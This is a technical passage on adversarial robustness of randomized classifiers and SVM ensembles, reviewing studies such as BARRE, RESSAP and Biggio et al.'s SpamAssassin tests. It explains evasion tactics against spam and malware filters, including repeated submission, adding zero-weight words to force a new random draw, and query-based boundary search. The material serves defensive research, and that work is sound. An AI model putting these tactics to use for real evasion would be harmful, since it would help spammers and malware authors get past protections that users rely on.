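BARRE differs from the method of Pinot and colleagues mainly in that it includes the new network in the attack, whereas their second network never trained against attacks on itself. On CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-20 networks, BARRE reached an accuracy of 47.35% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network scored 41.99%, and a mixture of five trained independently from different random starting points scored 45.77%. So randomization did help once every member was robust, but most of the gain came from having several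 robust networks. With four ResNet-18 networks, BARRE scored 52.13%, the single network 48.72% and the independently trained mixture 51.43%.

These results are far from the theoretical limit. If all five ResNet-20 networks had the same 58% risk as the first, the limit for the mixture would be 58%/5, or about 12%, but the measured risk was 53%. A change that fools one of these networks usually fools others too. The attack used in the experiments is also not exact, so the true risks may be higher.

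### Attacks based on a sample of draws

An attacker who doesn't know the distribution exactly, or who faces too many possible boundaries to list, can attack the average of a sample of draws. Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022), analyze this case. For linear classifiers they give an exact condition. Suppose the system makes its prediction with a boundary that labels the original input x correctly. A change of length ‖δ‖ fails against this boundary if and only if

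‖δ‖ < |f(x)| / (‖w‖ cos α),

where f and w belong to the boundary used for the prediction, and α is the angle between the attack and the shortest path to it. If α is 90° or more, no change in that direction works, however long it is.

The earlier SVM with 784 noisy weights shows how much sampling helps. For the image at distance 1.4 from the mean boundary, an attacker who averages n draws needs a change of about 1.4 · √(1 + 1/n) to fool half of the fresh draws:

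| Draws the attacker averages | Length of the change |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.41 |
| unlimited | 1.40 |

An attack that uses ten draws removes most of the protection. Däubener and Fischer found that several kinds of randomized neural network also became less accurate under attack as the attack used more draws. The number of draws the network averaged for its own prediction mattered much less. For a CIFAR-10 network that switches off parts of itself at random, accuracy under attack stayed at about 47% whether it averaged one draw or 100. The largest change among their six networks was a rise from 44.7% to 48.0%.

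They also argue that sampling cannot fully remove the benefit of randomness, because even a perfect estimate of the average direction is at an angle to the next boundary the system draws. For the noisy SVM, this angle is about 45°, but the drawn boundary is also closer to the image than the mean boundary is. These two effects cancel exactly, so the attacker still needs a change of 1.4. The angle is therefore not evidence that a randomized SVM is harder to fool than its mean.

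More draws help the attacker only if their average is a sensible target, as it is for Gaussian weights, which cluster around their mean. With the two lines above, an attacker who targets the average still ends up at the point that fools neither, even with unlimited draws.

### Learning the distribution from labels

The query attacks on linear SVMs described earlier, such as multi-line search, rely on a single answer for each input. If the classifier is redrawn for every query, the attacker has to submit the same input many times and count the labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, again, a label's share among n answers exceeds its true probability by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²), and the same bound applies to falling short by t or more.

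The attacker can tell a rate of 60% from one of 40% by checking whether more than half of the answers are positive. With t = 0.1, about 230 answers keep the chance of a mistake below 1% in either case. Telling 60% from 50% requires a cutoff at 55%, so t is 0.05 and the bound gives about 921 answers, although the number actually needed is about 530 by a normal approximation. Telling 51% from 49% takes about 23,000 answers by the same bound, because halving the gap quadruples the number.

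Tracing a boundary precisely therefore takes many queries. Lowd and Meek's method needs fewer than 9,000 answers for a fixed SVM with 784 features. Repeating each query 230 times raises the total to about two million, and it grows further as the binary search approaches the inputs that get either label half the time. A provider may well notice so many similar messages.

However, an attacker can also exploit the randomness. With repeated queries, the attacker can estimate how often a randomized SVM returns each label, and so tell whether a small change has brought the input closer to the boundary. A fixed SVM's label doesn't show this. In the earlier example of a single noisy prediction, an image at distance 1.4 got the wrong label 0.3% of the time, and 3.6% of the time after moving 0.5 toward the boundary. In 200 queries, the attacker would see about one error or none before the move and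 about seven after it. For Gaussian weights, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) even gives the average score in units of its spread. The attacker can therefore improve an input step by step without reconstructing the weights.

### Trying again

Adversarial risk describes a single prediction. If an altered input gets past a fresh draw with probability p, then the probability that at least one of n copies gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

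The best change to the positive input in the three-line example succeeds one time in three. In five tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%. If an attacker needs only one piece of malware to get through, reducing the success rate per try from 1 to 1/3 therefore gives little protection. A bulk spammer cares about the share of messages that arrive, so 1/3 is still the right figure for spam.

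Fresh draws can even let through spam that nobody has altered. Suppose the designer allows up to 5% of draws to mislabel a training example, as in the earlier rule for choosing the spread. If 5% of draws mislabel a particular spam message and a spammer sends 20 copies, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A fixed SVM that labels the message correctly would stop all 20.

If the system instead draws one boundary and keeps it, repeating a failed input is useless, but trying a different change is not. In the three-line example, the attacker can aim at each line in turn:

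| Tries | At least one success, fresh draws | At least one success, one draw kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 87% | 100% |

After the first success, the same change works every time against the kept line, but only a third of the time against fresh draws. Fresh draws are therefore better against an attacker who experiments and then sends in bulk. Keeping the draw is better against an attacker who just resends the same message, because the chance that any of the 20 copies of the 5% message above gets through stays at 5%.

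A provider could combine the two by using a secret key to calculate the draw from the message, so that identical messages are always classified by the same boundary. A spammer then can't get a new draw by resending the same message. But if the draw depends on the whole text, the spammer can still get a new one by adding a word that has no weight in any of the filters, which doesn't change the message's score under any of them.

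Limiting failed attempts is a more reliable defense. If the provider blocks an account after its first detected message, the attacker in the three-line example loses an average of two accounts before each success. Blocking accounts therefore imposes the kind of penalty under which a mixture can beat every fixed classifier.

### Testing a randomized defense

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-examined a neural network that processes each image at several resolutions with random noise, shifts and color changes. The network also makes predictions from several of its layers and combines them with a special voting rule. It had done well under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues trained it from the published code and strengthened the attack step by step, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

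| Attack (each of the last three adds to the one before) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy with plain averaging instead of the voting rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

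The figures come from only 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the two-to-four-point variation between the ten runs. Randomness was only part of the reason AutoAttack had been less effective. Replacing the voting rule in the attacked copy lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points, whereas the first round of averaging over draws lowered it by five. In a separate test, increasing the number of draws per step was crucial up to about 100, but further increases brought no consistent improvement.

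Two existing checks would have revealed the weakness of the original test. The first plots the loss around an image. With the randomness on, the plot was full of spikes that trap a gradient attack, and averaging over draws partly smoothed them out. The second retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defense were weak evidence of robustness.

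In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues chained several attack stages together and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output, so some changes ended up ten times larger than the budget allowed. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. They also attacked images that the network had initially mislabelled, because another random draw might have labelled them correctly.

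Someone testing a randomized SVM can calibrate an approximate attack more directly, by comparing it with the exact search on small mixtures. For a mixture of up to about ten hyperplanes, the exact search solves at most 1,023 small convex problems per input and gives the true adversarial risk. An attack that finds a lower risk on these mixtures will also understate the risk of larger ones, where no exact figure is available.

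## What is gained by combining random selection with an ensemble of SVMs?

An ensemble can make evasion harder because one change to an input has to move it across several boundaries at once. Random selection also keeps the attacker from knowing which of these boundaries will classify the input. In a test of RESSAP, a system that combines the two, the ensemble provided nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks, and random selection added about three percentage points.

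### The cost of fooling two boundaries

Suppose two linear SVMs label an input correctly and it lies at distance d from both boundaries. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit vectors that point from the input straight toward the two boundaries, and let θ be the angle between them. A change δ reaches both boundaries only if u₁·δ and u₂·δ are each at least d. Adding these conditions gives (u₁ + u₂)·δ ≥ 2d. Since u₁ + u₂ has length 2cos(θ/2), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies

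‖δ‖ ≥ d / cos(θ/2).

A step of exactly this length, midway between u₁ and u₂, reaches both boundaries.

| Angle θ | Shortest change that reaches both boundaries |
| --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00d |
| 45° | 1.08d |
| 90° | 1.41d |
| 120° | 2.00d |
| 150° | 3.86d |
| 180° | impossible |

If two parallel boundaries lie in the same direction from an input, the shortest step across the farther one also crosses the nearer one, so crossing both requires no larger a step. The same can happen at larger angles. At 60°, for example, the shortest step to a boundary at distance 2 also reaches one at distance 1.

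Suppose a coin toss chooses between two SVMs whose boundaries are perpendicular (θ = 90°) and each at distance 1 from the input (d = 1). An attacker who knows which SVM was chosen needs a change of length 1. Without that knowledge, a change of length 1 succeeds half the time, and succeeding every time requires a length of 1.41.

A fixed classifier that averages the two can protect this input better than random selection. If both weight vectors have length 1, their average has length cos(θ/2), while the average score is still d. The input is therefore d/cos(θ/2), or 1.41, from the averaged classifier's boundary. An attack with length between 1 and 1.41 can fool the randomly selected classifier half the time but never the averaged one. Averaging does not always work, though. The three lines in the earlier example have normals that add up to zero, so their average gives every input the same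 label, even though their majority vote makes no errors.

### What hiding the draw adds

In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2008) measured the effect of secrecy separately. Their attacker gains 5 for every spam message that gets through, minus a penalty for changes. As in the earlier example with a fee per attack, hiding the draw can make some attacks unprofitable.

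They tested the idea on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that adds up the weighted results of several hundred tests. They computed 100 sets of weights by training a linear SVM on 100 random samples of 1,000 emails. The simulated attacker knew all 100 sets and could lower the score of any test, at a cost equal to the reduction. On 55,419 later emails from the TREC 2007 collection, the results were:

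| Attacker | Spam missed |
| --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.97% |
| Knows which set of weights is in use | 19.55% |
| Knows only the 100 sets and their probabilities | 11.21% |

Secrecy prevented about 45% of the additional misses. False alarms stayed at 0.69%, since the attacker changed only spam.

This result depends on the cost of the attacker's changes. Biggio and colleagues put the attacker's average profit per message at 0.98 with knowledge of the draw and 0.56 without. Both figures equal five times the share of spam missed, so they apparently leave out that cost. The test also did not include a fixed filter with the average of the 100 sets of weights, so it doesn't show that a random draw is better than averaging. Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (2010) that the earlier results were not clear-cut because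 the cost model relied on unrealistic assumptions.

Other researchers randomized the features. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes a defense that trains two classifiers on randomly selected feature subsets and switches between them at random. Under attack, it labelled 86.8% of inputs correctly, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier that used all the features. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) reports a similar gain for SVMs that detect manipulated images. When attackers altered the pixels, their success rate fell from nearly 100% to less than 40%, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. Both defenses change which features the classifier uses and hide that choice from the attacker, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from secrecy.

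A designer can also hide information with a secret random projection, multiplying every input x by a random matrix A and training a linear SVM on the result. The SVM's score is v·(Ax) + b, where v is its weight vector. This equals (Aᵀv)·x + b, so the boundary in the original features is still a single hyperplane, which an evasion attacker can find by querying the classifier. Random projections are better suited to defending against poisoning, because an attacker who doesn't know A has more trouble working out which training examples would do the most damage.

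### Averaging SVMs trained on different data

Two standard methods produce varied ensemble members. Bagging trains each member on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. The random subspace method trains each member on a random subset of the features.

The variety does not protect an input if the members only divide up the evidence. Take the earlier SVM with a weight of 1/28 on each of 784 pixels, and an image with score 1.4. Give each of four members 196 of the pixels with the same weights, and suppose that each member's score is 0.35. Because the members share no pixels, their weight vectors are perpendicular. The distances are:

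| Attacker's norm | Fool one member | Fool all four | Fool the original SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ℓ1 | 9.8 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can fool all four members with the same budget needed to fool one, because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. In the ℓ2 norm, fooling all four requires a perturbation twice as long as fooling one does, but each member's boundary is only half as far away as the original SVM's. A random draw from the four therefore never protects this image better than the original SVM does, and protects it less against perturbations with ℓ2 lengths between 0.7 and 1.4.

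Retraining can help because a member that lacks the strongest features has to use others. In the 2010 paper, Biggio and colleagues tested whether this makes the weights more even, so that a spammer has to change more features, as with Sec-SVM. They averaged the members' scores, so each ensemble was a single linear classifier with the average weights. Only the training was random, and a prediction took no more computation than with one SVM.

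They trained on 20,000 emails from TREC 2007 and tested on the next 20,000. One filter used the presence or absence of 20,000 words, and the other used the results of 549 SpamAssassin tests. Their evenness score runs from 0, if a single feature has all the weight, to 1, if all weights are equally large. For ensembles of 20 SVMs, the scores included:

| Method | Word filter | SpamAssassin tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
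| Single SVM | 0.233 | 0.147 |
| Bagging, 30% of the examples per member | 0.274 | 0.143 |
| Random subspaces, 30% of the features per member | 0.251 | 0.434 |
| SpamAssassin's default weights | – | 0.601 |

Against an attacker who knew the weights, bagging always made the word filter more robust, but random subspaces never improved the SVM version. In the SpamAssassin tests, random subspaces nearly always helped and bagging made little difference.

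According to Biggio and colleagues, the SpamAssassin result arises because only nine of the tests, those linked to its built-in text classifier, separate spam from legitimate mail very well. A single SVM relies heavily on these nine. An ensemble member given a random 30% of the tests has fewer than three of the nine on average, so it must give more weight to the other tests. With bagging, every member can still use all nine.

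SpamAssassin's developers had adjusted the default weights by hand to make the filter more robust. These weights resisted attacks much better than the single SVM or the bagged ones, but under strong attacks the random subspace ensembles did as well as the default weights and sometimes better. Without an attack, the ensembles were slightly less accurate than the single SVM. On a measure with a maximum of 0.1, the ensemble in the table scored 0.0968 and the single SVM 0.0983.

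In the same paper, attackers who knew less about a filter had to change more words. Against a word filter based on logistic regression, another linear method, an attacker who knew the weights could lower this measure to 0.08 by changing fewer than 20 words per message. An attacker with a partly scrambled ranking of the words had to change more than 60, and one who picked words at random had to change more than 400.

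Smutz and Stavrou (2016) also found that, for malware detectors, randomly sampling features was critical to an SVM ensemble's resistance to evasion, and that bagging the training data did not improve it. This agrees with the SpamAssassin result but not with the result for the word filter, where bagging worked better.

Another approach trains each new member on data altered by an attack. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) does this with perturbations that depend on the SVMs already in the ensemble. On digit images, one version was clearly more accurate than a single robust SVM, especially under strong attacks. On data drawn from normal distributions, the gain was small. On a breast cancer data set, the ensembles could do better under strong attacks but did worse under weak ones.

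The training loss can also produce variety. The hinge loss is convex, so training an SVM repeatedly on the same data normally leads to the same boundary. The 0–1 loss only counts errors, and many hyperplanes make the same small number of them. Searches with different random starting points can therefore end at different boundaries, even with the same examples and features, though the angles between these boundaries may be small. A vote among such members also has no useful gradient, because its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to the other, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence of robustness.

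### RESSAP

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, combine varied members with random selection. Their method, RESSAP, starts from a classifier that the designer has already trained, such as an SVM:

1. Score each feature for importance and robustness. To measure importance, shuffle the feature's values among the examples and record how much accuracy falls. To measure robustness, add a little random noise to the feature and record how much accuracy changes. The importance score is the feature's share of the total fall over all features. The robustness score is 1 minus its share of the total change. The sum of the two scores is the feature's resilience.
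2. Choose t subsets of the d features. The first contains the top d/t features of a ranking, the second the top 2d/t, and so on up to all d, rounding up where necessary. Half of the subsets use the resilience ranking, a quarter use importance and a quarter use robustness.
3. Train one classifier on each subset, after adding Gaussian noise to the training data.
4. For every prediction, draw a third of the classifiers at random, add up the probabilities they give to each label, and output the label with the highest total.

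The resilience score doesn't reliably identify features that are both important and robust. It equals 1 plus the feature's share of the importance minus its share of the sensitivity to noise. A feature that the original classifier ignores has a zero share of both, so it scores 1, the same as a feature with 30% of each. The robustness ranking puts ignored features first.

Subsets from the same ranking are also nested, which limits how much the ensemble's members can differ. If one linear member gives equal weights to the top five features and another gives equal weights to all ten, their weight vectors are only 45° apart. When an input is equally far from both boundaries, the smallest perturbation that fools both members is only 8% larger than the smallest that fools one.

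Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues tested RESSAP on 600 synthetic points with ten features. The label of a point depended on whether its distance from the origin was above or below the median. They trained ten classifiers and used about three for each prediction. The attacker saw only the labels and used the multi-line search of Nelson and colleagues. The last column gives the share of inputs for which the attacker needed more queries than against the original SVM:

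| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | More queries than the SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SVM | 94.2% | 100% | – |
| RESSAP without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.45% | 61.41% |
| RESSAP without random selection | 96.5% | 35.63% | 65.50% |
| RESSAP without added noise | 97.2% | 36.80% | 68.26% |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.49% | 78.08% |

Without random selection, the ensemble lowered attack success from 100% to 35.63%. Adding random selection lowered it by another 3.1 points and did not reduce accuracy. By comparison, adding feature selection to an otherwise complete system lowered attack success by 19 points.

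The difference of 3.1 points could be due to chance. Even if the attacker had started from all 600 points and the two tests were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. The effect on queries is larger, at 12.6 points, and less likely to be due to chance. We would also expect this effect, because random selection should give the attacker inconsistent answers.

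The choice of attack may explain much of the ensemble's success. Multi-line search moves along feature directions, and if only three of the ten members use a feature, changing it does not affect the other seven. Each member's probability also stays between 0 and 1, however far the attacker pushes the feature, so three members cannot outweigh seven confident ones. An attacker who changes several features at once might succeed much more often, with or without random selection.

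Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and did not compare RESSAP with other robust designs. They also used only ten features, far fewer than the thousands in a typical spam filter. The true boundary between the two classes in their data is part of a sphere, and they do not state which kernel the original SVM used, so the results may not apply to linear SVMs.

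### Adapting the search to random answers

Multi-line search was built for fixed classifiers. Before he worked on RESSAP, Madani (2021), in his dissertation *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence*, showed that it misjudges randomized ones. He developed a version that estimates how often the system flags an input:

1. Submit the same input several times and record how often the system flags it.
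2. Fit a smooth curve to these rates along each feature direction, using Gaussian process regression, a method that also estimates how uncertain the curve is at each point.
3. Submit the input where the curve is most uncertain, update the curve, and repeat until little uncertainty remains.
4. Choose the input closest to the original that gets through as often as the attacker wants.

In one toy test, the system chose at random among circles of radius 5, 6 and 7 and flagged everything inside the chosen circle. An attacker starting at the center therefore had to move an input by 7 to get past all three circles. The ordinary search used 57 queries and stopped an average of 1.58 short of this distance. The adapted search used 254 queries and went 0.55 beyond it, so its input got past all three.

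In a second test with one feature and thresholds at 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary search used 34 queries and stopped 0.62 short. The adapted search used 122 and was off by 0.002. Madani concludes that when the inputs the system might flag form a convex region, randomness increases the number of queries an attacker must submit by only a constant factor.

These examples are very small, but they suggest how the RESSAP test could have been stronger. A few unlucky draws may lead an attacker using the ordinary search to give up on an input, or to settle for one that evades the classifier only some of the time. The adapted search would show how much of the remaining protection disappears when the attacker repeats queries.

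An attacker can also learn an ensemble's boundary when its answers are not random. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a well-informed attacker evaded a majority vote of models trained on different feature subsets. The attacker combined information about the subsets to build inputs that closely resembled legitimate ones. The paper then tests a version that answers at random according to the ensemble's probabilities, so its answers vary most when the models disagree.

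### Random selection without variety

*MAC-Layer Spoofing Detection and Prevention in IoT Systems* (Madani, Vlajic and Sadeghpour, 2020) applies random selection to wireless devices, and Madani, Vlajic and Maljevic published further work on the approach in 2022. A device identifies itself by its MAC address, which an attacker can copy. The receiver therefore also checks whether the signal is about as strong as usual. This example shows what random selection does when the decision rules hardly differ, although the check is not an SVM.

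According to Madani's dissertation, the attacker adjusts the transmission power and learns from the receiver's acknowledgments which settings work. The defense creates several nested ranges of acceptable signal strength and picks one at random to judge incoming messages. A narrower range stops more fake messages but also rejects more real ones. In the simulation, the defender used ten ranges and wrongly rejected about 10% of real messages.

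Against a fixed detector, the attacker found a power setting that achieved almost exactly the intended success rate. Against the randomized detector, the attacker fell further short of higher targets and needed more queries for them. But a signal near the middle of the narrowest range passes whichever rule is drawn because, as with parallel boundaries, a signal that fools the strictest rule fools them all. Random selection makes this setting harder to find but does not stop it from working once the attacker has found it. Part of the measured gain may come from the narrow ranges, which a fixed detector could also use.

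### Disagreement as an alarm

A system that runs every member of its ensemble can also use their disagreement to flag uncertain inputs for closer inspection. Smutz and Stavrou, in *When a Tree Falls* (2016), treat a prediction as unreliable if enough members vote against the others. This check requires no randomness at prediction time and no computation beyond running the ensemble.

An ensemble that raises an alarm when too few members agree forces an attacker to fool more of them. Suppose 100 linear SVMs have perpendicular weight vectors and an input is at distance d from each boundary. The smallest change that fools k of them has an ℓ2 norm of d√k, so an attacker needs a change of about 7.1d to fool half the members and about 8.7d to fool three quarters. If the system raises the alarm whenever fewer than three quarters agree, an attack that avoids it has to be about 22% larger than one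 that fools only half. The gain disappears if the boundaries are nearly parallel, because a change that fools one member then fools the others too.

If the system drew a single member for each prediction, it would lose this information because the other members would not vote. RESSAP's random third still allows a comparison, but its three members give a much rougher measure of agreement.

The alarm works only if a person or a second detector can examine the uncertain inputs. Some of these inputs will be legitimate, and an attacker can submit many more that split the vote, to overload the person or detector checking them.
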